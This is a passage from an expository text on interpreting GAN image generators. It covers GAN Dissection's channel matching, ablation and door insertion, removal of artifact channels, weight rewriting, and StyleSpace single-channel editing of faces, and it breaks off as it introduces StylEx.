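An influence map shows where a group of channels acts, but someone still has to look at the pictures to decide what the group does. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead start with a list of named objects, such as trees, doors and sofas. They look for channels that are active where each object appears, then test whether those channels cause the generator to draw it. Most of their experiments use Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. Each copy of the network generates one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms.

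### Matching channels to objects

The names come from a segmentation network, which assigns object classes to the pixels of an image. It learned to do this from photographs that people had labelled by hand, and it recognises 336 classes of object. Bau and colleagues run it on the generated pictures. They then enlarge a channel's activation map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. The match between a channel and an object is the intersection over union:

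IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled as the object) / (pixels marked, labelled as the object, or both),

where both counts are averages over many pictures. If a channel marks 4 pixels, a tree covers 5, and 3 of these are the same, the union has 6 pixels and the IoU is 0.5.

The threshold is the value t that maximizes

I(marked, labelled) / H(marked, labelled).

Here, I is the mutual information, which measures how much the marks reduce our uncertainty about the labels, and H is the uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 1 if marks and labels always coincide and 0 if they are unrelated.

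In the dining-room generator, one channel in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. Most matches are looser. Bau and colleagues count a channel as matching an object if the IoU is above 0.05 and the marks agree with the labels on more than 75% of pixels. Part of the mismatch comes from the coarse grid, since a map in layer 4 has only 8 × 8 values and each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

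Matches are most common in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 hidden convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no matches, though two channels tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many channels that matched objects or parts of objects, and from layer 10 onward most matches were with materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar peak in a kitchen generator, where layer 5 had 19 channels for whole objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material.

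A layer can represent an object even if no single channel matches it. Bau and colleagues point out that every layer holds all the information the later layers need to draw the picture. The first layer must therefore represent the sofa somehow, probably through mixtures of channels, which a search through single channels cannot find.

To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people the image regions where each of the 512 channels in layer 4 of the living-room generator was most active. Between five and nine people described each channel in a word or two. For 201 channels, at least half of the answers were the same word. The segmentation method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201 channels. Of these labels, 104 matched the word people had used, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

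Some of the five labels were rejected because people had seen only the 20 pictures with the strongest activity, while the method used 1,000, rather than because of segmenter errors. One channel was mostly active on sofas in the top 20 but on ceilings in the larger sample.

The remaining 47 channels show that the method can find only concepts the segmenter can label. One channel was consistently active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, as in a letterboxed film. People recognised the pattern at once, but the segmenter has no class for it.

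The segmenter can also mislabel unrealistic pictures, because it was trained on real photographs. In an older GAN that generates distorted bedrooms, it labelled one channel "swimming pool". Bau and colleagues suggest ignoring channels whose most strongly activating pictures have a high FID. In the older GAN, this reduced the number of named channels from 172 to 124 and removed the class "sky". Mislabelling could also affect the experiments below, since edited pictures may be less realistic than unedited ones.

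### Measuring what a group causes

A channel can be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw it. To test this, Bau and colleagues force a set of channels U off and on at chosen locations. Ablation sets the channels to zero. Insertion sets each channel to a constant k, its average value at locations where the object is present. The average causal effect of the set on an object class c is

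ACE = average of s(inserted image) − average of s(ablated image),

where s is 1 at pixels that the segmenter labels as c and 0 elsewhere. The averages run over latent vectors and locations. If trees cover 50% of the tested pixels after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is 0.45. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide by how often the object normally appears. If trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 0.45 becomes 2.25.

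A single number for both edits can hide a difference between them. A set of channels that raises trees from 20% to 50% when switched on, but cannot remove them when switched off, has an effect of 0.3. A set that raises them from 20% to 35% when switched on and lowers them to 5% when switched off has the same effect.

There are far too many possible sets to test one by one, so Bau and colleagues give each channel a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the edit applies to it. If r is the channel's normal value, the two edits become

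ablated value = (1 − α) × r,

inserted value = α × k + (1 − α) × r.

For a channel with r = 0.4, k = 2 and α = 0.25, ablation gives 0.3 and insertion gives 0.8. Because the picture now changes gradually with α, gradient descent can improve all 512 numbers together. It minimizes

−ACE + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the length of the list of α values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours small sets of channels. The search starts from the IoU scores, so the channels that best match the object begin with the largest α.

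Bau and colleagues then keep the 20 channels with the largest α and drop the others. They use 20 for every object and network to compare the results fairly, so the number does not measure how many channels an object needs.

Unlike hybridization, both edits use constants, and no door that the generator draws by itself need have all 20 average values at once.

### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

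In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 of the 512 channels in one layer removed most of the pixels showing people. Ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the pixels showing curtains or windows. Ablating the sets for tables and chairs only made these objects smaller or fewer. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them.

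Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the type of scene practically requires it. For example, a conference room needs chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that common objects use more channels. In the living-room generator, 65 channels in layer 4 matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave most of those channels active. One could help distinguish the two explanations by switching off larger sets of channels until the chairs disappeared and checking what happened to the rest of the room.

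Ablation also removes only some of the trees. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 channels in layer 4 of a church generator that best matched trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures by 53.3%. Other channels must also be able to produce trees. Similarly, a single channel in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet some pictures had large windows while this channel was inactive.

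Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. But the later layers might instead generate those parts only once the tree signal is gone, based on the visible wall around them. One could distinguish these explanations by looking for the hidden window in the activation maps before removing the tree.

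In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) obtained similar substitutions in a DCGAN face generator. They removed many different combinations of channels, averaged each channel's effect on each pixel, and clustered the channels by these effects. Removing a cluster for brown hair made the person blond, and removing one for blond hair made the person brunette. Removing the teeth cluster changed an open smile to one with closed lips. But when they removed the eye and teeth clusters together, a dark patch appeared around the eyes.

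Dixit and colleagues suggest that hair and smiles have natural alternatives but eyes do not, which is close to the explanation for the conference-room chairs. They also attribute the realistic closed lips to adversarial training. That can only be an indirect cause, because the generator did not train with missing channels and the discriminator is not used after training. More likely, the channels that remain after the teeth are removed resemble those of an ordinary closed-lip smile. When Broad and colleagues removed an eye cluster in StyleGAN2, skin filled the gap instead of a dark patch, so a missing group may have a good substitute in one network and none in another.

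### Removing visual faults

Some channels are most active in pictures with obvious faults, or artifacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 channels in layer 4, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 artifact channels. They then ablated these channels and compared the resulting pictures with real photographs. In his thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau also tested an automatic method. For each channel, he took the 10,000 of 200,000 pictures that activated it most and computed their FID. He then selected the 20 channels with the worst scores.

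| Ablated channels | FID to real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random channels | 43.17 |
| 20 channels chosen by eye | 27.14 |
| 20 channels chosen automatically | 27.6 |
| All 30 channels from either choice | 26.1 |

The two choices shared only ten channels but worked almost equally well. People also judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for pictures with 20 random channels removed.

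The random control makes this more convincing than many of the earlier edits, because it rules out the possibility that removing any 20 channels would help. However, the test used 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artifact channels. The figures therefore measure how well the edit repairs bad pictures, and the improvement across all the generator's pictures is probably smaller.

A channel can also be faulty at one location and useful at another. In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) therefore treated every position in every activation map as a separate neuron. For a StyleGAN2 face generator, they counted how often each neuron was positive across 30,000 latent vectors. Bad pictures tended to have many rare neurons switched on, meaning neurons that were positive in at most 30% of pictures. Setting these neurons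 to zero in three early layers lowered the FID of the repaired pictures from 48.9 to 29.6 and required no artifact labels. Removing random neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0.

Removing rare neurons did not beat removing random ones in every layer. In the first layer alone, random removal gave an FID of 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 for rare neurons. Rare neurons also produce unusual features that are not faults. When Choi and colleagues raised the limit from 30% to 50%, the pictures began to lose their individual features. When they kept the 30% limit but extended the edit to a fourth layer, the FID rose again to 39.2.

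### A door in the wall but not in the sky

Ablation cannot show how a group's effect depends on the surroundings, because the object it removes is already in a suitable place. Bau and colleagues therefore inserted doors into church scenes. They found 20 door channels in layer 4 and set them to their typical door values at a single location in the 8 × 8 grid.

On a building, this usually produced a door. Its size, material, style and orientation varied from church to church and matched the wall, although the 20 inserted values were always the same. Insertion worked especially well where there was already a window, and inserting a door on top of an existing one could make it larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

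The 2020 paper repeats the test at every location in 10,000 pictures, with somewhat different constants, and counts the new door pixels with a segmenter. Doors were again easy to add to buildings and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The segmenter might miss a door in the sky, which would exaggerate the difference. But the example pictures show no door on the tree either, so missed doors cannot be the whole explanation.

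The inserted values were always the same, so the differences between the doors must come from the other channels and from neighbouring locations. The group can trigger a door, but the later layers use the surroundings to determine whether it appears and what it looks like. The experiment may understate the group's role, because averaging over many doors removes any information about a particular door that the 20 channels normally carry. Copying their values from one church to another, as in hybridization, would show whether they also carry some of the door's style.

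By the exact definition, the door channels are probably not a module, because typical door values presumably never occur together with the values for open sky. Inserting a door into the sky still gives a valid picture, because the sky barely changes. An edit that changes nothing is always faithful, so a high rate of valid pictures would be weak evidence that one can control doors independently of the scene.

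The later layers do not need a separate mechanism that checks whether a door makes sense. One ordinary nonlinear step is enough, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Let a channel in the next layer compute

door + wall − 1,

with negative results replaced by zero. On a building, where the wall signal is 0.9, raising the door signal from 0 to 0.8 takes the channel from 0 to 0.7. In the sky, where the wall signal is 0, the same change takes the sum from −1 to −0.2, and the output stays at 0.

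Bau and colleagues measured how the insertion changed the later layers of the real network. They divided the change in each channel by that channel's average absolute value, so that channels with large values would not dominate the average. The average change grew with each layer and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the last hidden layer, the change was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

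Bau, Zhu and colleagues write in *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short account of the same work, that later layers can "veto" a door in an unsuitable place. The measurements fit this description, but they also fit the small example, in which nothing cancels the door signal and the next channel fails to respond. The size of a change does not show which happened. Bau and colleagues ended with the open questions of why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal.

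All of these edits also act on one layer at a time. In BEGAN, a swap worked much better when it covered two successive layers. Editing both layer 4 and layer 5 might therefore insert doors where editing layer 4 alone cannot. That would help show where the suppression begins.

### Changing the rule instead of the channels

In his thesis, Bau attributes the missing doors to a rule the network learned about where doors belong. Activations change with every picture, but a rule applies to all of them, so he argues that the rule must be in the weights. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a way to change such rules.

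They treat a convolutional layer as a table that pairs keys with values. A key is the list of all incoming channels' values at one location, and might represent the top of a tower. The value is the small pattern of features that the layer produces in response, such as a pointed roof. If we ignore the nonlinear steps, the layer computes

value = W × key,

where W contains its weights. To assign a new value to one key, they change the weights to

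new W = W + Λ × dᵀ, with d = C⁻¹ × key.

The matrix C records which incoming channels tend to be active together. The list d determines which keys the change affects, and Λ is chosen to give the selected key its new value.

Suppose a layer has two incoming and two outgoing channels. The key for a tower top is (1, 0) and the key for a treetop is (0, 1). The value (1, 0) draws a point and (0, 1) draws leaves. Before the edit, the columns of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so towers get points and trees get leaves. Changing the first column to (0, 1) puts leaves on the towers without changing the trees. Real keys overlap, so a change for one usually affects others. Multiplying by C⁻¹ selects the change that disturbs the other pairs least, measured by squared error.

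In a StyleGAN2 church generator, one such edit replaced domes with spires and changed 92% of the dome pixels. Another replaced domes with trees but changed only 49%. Trees growing from towers are about as out of place as doors in trees, yet the later layers drew at least some of them, so these layers do not block every odd combination.

The experiment most relevant to the door question used a kitchen generator in which switching on the window channels also adds bright reflections to shiny tables. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and searched for a change to one layer that would swap bright and dim reflections. After that change, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. A relationship between distant parts of a picture can therefore depend on a single direction in one layer's weights.

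They also compared weight editing directly with ablation. The church generator sometimes adds text that resembles the watermarks on stock photographs. The table gives the number of visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

| Edit | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 text channels set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 text channels set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One change to the weights | 0 | 0 |

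Ablating 60 channels also began to alter the churches, while changing the weights had little effect on them. One likely reason is that zeroing a channel removes everything it contributes, whereas the new weights respond mainly to the combination of channels that precedes the text.

These experiments only partly answer the open question. They make it plausible that a rule about doors and sky lies in the weights of a few later layers, but Bau and colleagues did not look for that rule or try to reverse it. A successful edit also does not prove that the rule was stored in the edited layer, because new weights in one layer can override a relationship that the network computes elsewhere.

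## Single style channels that control one attribute of a face

Bau and colleagues edited 20 channels at a time to remove trees or add doors, but a much smaller edit can be enough in StyleGAN2. This network multiplies each channel by its own number, called a style channel, before every convolution. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that changing just one of these numbers can turn a person's hair grey or add lipstick while the rest of the face stays nearly the same.

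### How one number can have a local effect

StyleGAN2 first turns its random latent vector into an intermediate vector w of 512 numbers. Each layer then computes its style channels from w by multiplying it by a matrix and adding constants. If sᵢ is the style channel for incoming map i, and k is one of the weights that the layer applies to that map, the layer uses

scaled weight = sᵢ × k.

Karras, Laine and colleagues explain in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) that this has the same effect as multiplying the map itself by sᵢ.

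A style channel has no position, so changing it rescales its whole feature map. The effect can still be local, because multiplication leaves zeros unchanged. Suppose one row of a beard channel's map is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), where the two nonzero values are on the chin. Doubling the style channel gives (0, 0, 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), so only the chin changes. In practice, the values elsewhere are rarely exactly zero, because StyleGAN2's leaky ReLU does not set negative values to zero. Later convolutions also spread the change a little.

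Another step has a slight effect everywhere. The layer divides all the scaled weights that lead to an outgoing map by

σ = √(sum of the squares of these scaled weights),

which stops strong style channels from making the whole map too strong. Raising one style channel therefore weakens the contributions of all the others. If 512 incoming channels start with equal weights, doubling one raises the sum of squares from 512 to 515 units, and the others lose about 0.3%. Multiplying it by ten raises the sum to 611, and the others lose about 8%. Moderate edits are therefore more likely to stay local.

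A generator for 1024 × 1024 faces has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on the feature maps that build up the picture. The other 3,040 belong to small extra layers, one at each resolution, that convert the maps to red, green and blue. Wu and colleagues found that perturbing these 3,040 changed colours but not shapes, and that none of the effects was local, so they searched for controls among the 6,048.

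The network computes all 9,088 style values from the 512 numbers in w, so the combinations it produces by itself have at most 512 dimensions. Changing one style channel alone almost always gives a combination outside this set. Single style channels are therefore generally not modules by the exact definition, and an edit works only if the later layers tolerate the new combination.

### Searching by region

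Wu and colleagues compute a gradient map for each style channel to find the channels that act on one part of the face. The map shows how much each location in the image responds to a tiny change in that channel. It requires only one image, while the influence maps of Besserve and colleagues require a swap between two. A segmentation network labels the hair, mouth and other regions of the same image, and Wu and colleagues reduce the gradient map and the segmentation map to 32 × 32 cells.

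For a region with n cells, they mark the n cells where the gradient is strongest and compute

overlap = (marked cells inside the region) / n².

Dividing by n² instead of n gives higher scores to small regions, where a match requires more precision. If 3 of 4 marked cells lie inside a small region, the overlap is 3/16, or 0.19. If 30 of 40 lie inside a larger one, the overlap is 30/1,600, or 0.02.

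They repeat this for 1,000 images and call a channel locally active if the same region has the highest overlap in most of them and no other region has the highest overlap more than half as often. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels were locally active. Most of these were in the middle layers, and 35% affected clothes and 21% affected hair. A car generator had 913 locally active channels and a bedroom generator had 421.

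A channel can pass this test with a very weak effect, since the number of marked cells depends only on the size of the region. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at the edits for nine regions of the portraits. They judged that 37 of the 45 channels ranked in the top five for each region had a meaningful effect, as did 103 of the 180 ranked in the top 20. Most of the 1,871 channels rank lower, so the number of useful controls may be much smaller. The researchers note that their count is subjective and may include several channels that do similar things.

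Some channels control very specific attributes. For example, four channels for the ear separately control its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

### Searching from example images

A user may want grey hair without knowing which of the many hair channels produces it. For this, Wu and colleagues compare the style channels of a few grey-haired faces with those of generated faces in general. For each example, they subtract a channel's overall mean and divide by its overall standard deviation. The result, δ, is the number of standard deviations by which the example is unusual. The relevance of the channel is

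relevance = |mean of δ over the examples| / standard deviation of δ over the examples.

Suppose three grey-haired faces have δ values of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in one channel and 0, 2 and 4 in another. Both channels have a mean of 2, but the first has a relevance of about 12 and the second only 1.2. The ratio is higher for channels that are unusual in the same way in every example.

A channel can have high relevance for grey hair without causing it. Grey-haired people in the training photographs are more likely to be old and to wear glasses, so channels for wrinkles and glasses can also rank highly. To test the candidates, the researchers change each channel and look at the resulting picture.

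The researchers looked for channels that control each of 26 face attributes. They started with the 40 attributes that come with the CelebA portraits and dropped those that were vague, intermediate or rare in the generated images. For each remaining attribute, they used a classifier to select 1,000 clear examples, then inspected the 30 channels with the highest relevance. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and for 14 of those, the top-ranked channel was a controlling one.

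Grey hair, lipstick and smiling each had one channel. Bangs (a fringe) had eight, each producing a different hairstyle, and three of them also controlled a receding hairline. Black and blond hair shared a channel, presumably because moving it one way darkens the hair and the other way lightens it. The 16 include earrings, although the researchers list that channel as entangled with gender.

The ten attributes for which the search found no controlling channel were "young", "chubby", high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, a big nose, big lips, straight hair, brown hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. This search missed channels for the last two, since the search by region found one for each. The 16 successes are therefore a lower bound on the number of attributes that single channels can control.

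Ten to thirty examples are usually enough to find a channel that the larger search had confirmed. In tests with sideburns, smiles and grey hair, such a channel ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time when the search used 20 examples and covered only channels active in the relevant region.

### Are style channels more disentangled than w?

Wu and colleagues also compared entire sets of numbers inside StyleGAN2. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with attribute classifiers, and trained models to predict each attribute from each set of numbers. They then gave each set three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number helps predict at most one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

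| Test | Numbers used | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Random latent vector | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Second | A separate w for each layer | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | Style channels | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The second test used less natural images, made by giving each of the 18 layers its own random w, so its scores can't be compared with those of the first.

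The style channels are computed from w, so they contain no extra information about the face. Their advantage in the first test could come partly from their number, because 9,088 channels offer more chances of a good match with an attribute than the 512 numbers in w. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because eighteen copies of w, which contain 9,216 numbers, still scored lower in the second test. A more likely reason is that each style channel affects only one feature map, while each number in w affects a whole layer.

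These scores measure how well a channel predicts an attribute, but a channel can predict grey hair without producing it. The test also left out intermediate faces, because it used only the 2% of images with the highest classifier outputs for each attribute and the 2% with the lowest.

### Measuring unwanted changes

To measure what an edit changes besides its target, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. They start with faces that show little or none of the target attribute and edit each until the classifier's raw output for that attribute, its logit, has changed by a fixed amount. They then apply classifiers for the other attributes to the pictures before and after. If Δlᵢ is the size of the change in the logit for attribute i, and σᵢ is that logit's standard deviation over many images, the mean Attribute Dependency is

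mean-AD = average of Δlᵢ/σᵢ over all other attributes and all edited images.

If making the hair grey changes the logits for youth, glasses and smiling by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations, mean-AD is the average, 0.3. The researchers also report the largest change, here 0.6, because one serious side effect may barely change an average over about 30 attributes.

They compared their single channels with two earlier methods that edit w. GANSpace finds the directions in which w varies most, and a person has to look through them for useful ones. InterFaceGAN trains a linear classifier to separate the w vectors of faces with and without an attribute, typically from about 10,000 examples of each, and moves w across the boundary. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single channels had a lower mean-AD at every strength tested. In the example pictures, both older methods aged the face when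 making the hair grey, and InterFaceGAN sometimes changed the person's identity when adding lipstick.

Some of this ageing occurs because grey hair and wrinkles tend to appear together in the photographs. A low mean-AD therefore indicates precise control, but it doesn't mean that the edited face is typical.

The measure also depends on classifiers trained on photographs in which attributes are correlated. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could label a man with obvious lipstick as not wearing any, and their grey-hair classifier could make the same mistake with a grey-haired woman. They therefore use changes in the logit, which tracked the visible attribute better than the logit's sign did. This only partly solves the problem, because a lipstick logit may still change when a face becomes more feminine. Attribute classifiers also cannot detect a change that none of their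 attributes describes.

Single-channel edits also changed the person's identity less than edits by the other two methods, as measured by a separate face-recognition network that does not use these attributes. This strengthens the conclusion for the three attributes tested, which were chosen because every method could edit them.

### When one channel is not enough

Lipstick is easy to control with a single channel because it is mostly one colour in one small region. Age shows in many parts of the face, and Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. They concluded that making a face older requires changing several of these channels together.

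An attribute confined to one part of the face can also need a group of channels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* that the single channel for a goatee produced an incomplete beard. This is because a style value only scales its channel's map. If the map across the chin is (0, 1, 1, 0), doubling it gives (0, 2, 2, 0), and no style value can make the beard reach the edges.

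Their method therefore edits both the style channels and the maps. It starts from an existing direction, such as one from InterFaceGAN, and sets it to zero for every channel that does not mainly affect the target region. For the few channels that matter most, it then adjusts the styles of the previous layer so that these channels' maps fill the region and stay near zero elsewhere. The other channels keep their original maps.

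Wang and colleagues compared the three approaches on 3,000 faces. An edit succeeded if it changed the target logit by one standard deviation before the face stopped looking realistic.

| Measure | Attribute | InterFaceGAN, editing w | One style channel | Group of channels and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Bangs | 95% | 78% | 97% |
| Success rate | Bushy eyebrows | 96% | 84% | 93% |
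| Success rate | Black hair | 93% | 58% | 84% |
| Share of pixel change inside the region | Bangs | 69% | 77% | 91% |
| Share of pixel change inside the region | Bushy eyebrows | 5% | 31% | 58% |
| Share of pixel change inside the region | Black hair | 52% | 78% | 86% |
| Mean-AD | Bangs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean-AD | Bushy eyebrows | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mean-AD | Black hair | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

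Edits to single channels were more local than InterFaceGAN's but failed more often, especially for black hair. Edits to the group of channels were even more local and succeeded about as often as InterFaceGAN's, except on black hair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single channels for bangs, because it used only the top-ranked channel of several. It also does not separate the effect of using more channels from the effect of reshaping their maps.

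A simple way to choose a group is to take the channels that most strongly affect an attribute classifier's output. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, computed these effects for 20 to 40 faces with the attribute and selected the top channels within one layer. For lipstick, they found the same single channel as Wu and colleagues. For "young", they found a wrinkle channel that the relevance ratio had missed, but editing it did not change the hair or eyebrows.

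For eyeglasses, Yan and colleagues' group of channels changed the target attribute by 5.28 standard deviations and the other attributes by an average of 0.71. Their best single channel changed them by 2.61 and 0.35, so the group had twice the effect with about the same ratio of wanted to unwanted change. But for grey hair, editing several channels gave unreliable results, because it is hard to decide how far to move each one. Yan and colleagues recommend using a single channel wherever one suffices.

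They also report that StyleSpace fails on eyeglasses, producing more unwanted than wanted change. But Wu and colleagues had listed four channels for glasses, and at least two of them are also in the newer list. The difference may therefore come from which channel was edited and how far, rather than from whether the search can find one. The comparison also favors the newer method because that method uses attribute classifiers both to select the channels and to score the results.

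### Copying or repainting a whole part

The methods so far start from a named attribute. In *Editing in Style*, Collins and colleagues start from a part of the face and copy its appearance from a reference image. For each channel c, the new style value is

new s_c = target s_c + q_c × (reference s_c − target s_c),

where q_c is between 0 and 1. If q_c is 0, the channel keeps its value, and if it is 1, the channel takes the reference's value.

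The simplest choice is to make q_c proportional to the channel's contribution to the chosen part. Suppose four channels contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05 to the eyes. If q_c takes these same values, the total effect on the eyes is 0.9² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.05², or 1.46. The effect elsewhere is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.59.

Collins and colleagues got better results with the stepwise selection described earlier, which copies the top channels completely, up to a limit on their effect elsewhere. With a limit of 0.5, it copies the first two channels. The effect on the eyes rises to 1.6 and the effect elsewhere falls to 0.4. On generated faces and bedrooms, this method also changed the rest of the image less for the same amount of change to the chosen part.

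The limits ranged from 20 to 100. No channel can add more than 1 to the total, so an edit that reaches its limit copies at least 20 channels. Groups of this size suit the purpose because another face's eyes differ in colour, shape and expression at once. A single style channel is better for changing only eye colour.

PandA, the method of Oldfield and colleagues, gives up style channels altogether and edits the feature maps. With Z for the maps of one layer, a for an appearance and p for a part, the edit is

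new Z = Z + α × a × pᵀ,

where α sets the strength. Because p specifies the positions directly, the method does not need a channel that happens to be active in the right place.

To compare methods, Oldfield and colleagues divided the change outside the target region by the change inside it, across 10,000 faces per edit. A lower ratio means a more local edit.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
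|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Even the best edits made slightly more total change outside the region than inside it. The outside is much larger, so the change at each pixel can be too faint to notice. Wu and colleagues state that their channels have no visible effect on other regions, but an edit that looks local can still change the rest of the picture slightly.

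Strictly local edits also have disadvantages. When PandA removes a tree, the tree's shadow stays behind. Oldfield and colleagues also find that editing feature maps tends to cause more artefacts than editing the latent vector, because such an edit can put an appearance where it never occurs.

### Editing real photographs

Editing a photograph first requires inversion, which means finding internal values that make the generator reproduce it. Wu and colleagues tried fitting a single w, a separate w for each layer, and the style channels themselves. The style channels gave the closest reconstruction and the single w the least accurate. When the researchers applied the same edits to the fitted values, the ranking reversed. The single w gave the most natural results, and the style channels produced obvious artefacts.

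Fitting 9,088 independent values makes the reconstruction good, but it also lets the fit use combinations that no w produces, as long as they reproduce this one photograph. The later layers never received such combinations in training, so there is little reason to expect them to respond normally when one value changes.

As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the values of the style channels from a photograph, then refined the predicted values for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand. The example pictures show good likenesses and clean edits. The researchers suggest that the encoder keeps the values close to those of ordinary generated images, and that 50 steps are too few to move them far.

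Inversion remains a weakness when editing real photographs. *Weak Segmentation-Guided GAN for Realistic Color Edition* (Auriau, Malherbe and Perrot, 2026) compared methods for recolouring hair, including a simple StyleSpace edit. The StyleSpace edit changed the background about ten times as much as the paper's own network did, and none of the five judges ever chose its result as the most realistic. The main problem was that the inverted face already differed from the photograph, so the comparison doesn't show that the hair channel itself works poorly.

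*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the style channels as controls but generates the image with a diffusion model. During training, StyleGAN2 produces two versions of an inverted photograph, one with a style channel changed and one without. Both contain the same inversion errors, so the difference between them mostly reflects the edit. A network learns to apply the corresponding change inside the diffusion model, which reconstructs the original photograph more accurately than StyleGAN2 does.

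### Pose, expression and the faces of macaques

Turning a head changes almost every pixel, but it seems to depend mainly on a small share of the style channels. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network to copy the pose and expression of a reference photograph by adding a correction to each of 4,928 style channels in a smaller StyleGAN2. Most corrections were small. Across ten edits with different references, the 50 largest corrections in each edit came from only 94 different channels, out of a possible 500.

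The same few dozen channels therefore seem to produce much of the effect of these edits, but all ten edits started from the same generated face. The ranking also used the raw size of each correction, which favours channels whose values normally vary a lot. To show that the 94 channels are sufficient, He and colleagues would have had to apply the corrections to those channels alone.

They did run such a test for whole layers. Keeping only the corrections in the first three of the 13 layers gave the most accurate pose but matched the expression poorly. Keeping the first eight matched the expression best. This fits the area each layer can affect, since a value entering the third layer can influence a square 251 pixels wide, almost the whole picture, while a value entering the seventh can influence one only 59 pixels wide.

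With only the later layers active, the pose score was surprisingly good, but the faces were visibly torn. The corrections had apparently moved the facial landmarks into the right positions without turning the head. An automatic score can be good even when the image is broken, which is another reason to look at the images.

Style channels are also useful for animal faces, for which ready-made attribute classifiers may not exist. In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on two species of macaque. Most of their photographs showed neutral faces, so they animated the photographs with movements from labelled videos. These videos also provided the labels for the search for style channels.

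They computed the relevance ratio separately for each expression, comparing it with the neutral face. To find channels for opening the mouth, they then took

average relevance for expressions with an open mouth − average relevance for expressions without one.

A channel important only for screaming scores lower than one also important for yawning and threatening. The average value of the top five channels distinguished open from closed mouths across 20 test animals, and changing the five together opened or closed the mouth. Another five did the same for the eyes. Some channels had individual effects, such as changing the direction of gaze or the size of the eyes.

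Part of this consistency may come from the training images, in which different animals make copies of the same movements. Igaue and colleagues chose the number five themselves and did not measure side effects, so a smaller group might work just as well. They hope to find channels that correspond to the individual muscle movements researchers now code by hand.

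## Using channel edits to test image classifiers

Changing one property of an image can also show what a separate classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels a portrait "young". If we add glasses, change nothing else, and the label becomes "old", the classifier must respond to glasses. Heat maps, a common way to explain classifiers, highlight the regions that matter for a decision, but they can't show whether the classifier responds to the size, colour or shape of what is there.

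In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) describe StylEx, a system they built to test image classifiers. It edits the style channels of a StyleGAN2 and searches for those that change a given classifier's decision.

### Training the generator with the classifier

An ordinary StyleGAN2 may have no channel for the property that a classifier uses, because the classifier plays no part in its training. For example, one trained on retinal photographs produced only healthy eyes. No edit of this generator could change the decision of the classifier the researchers wanted to explain, which detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina.

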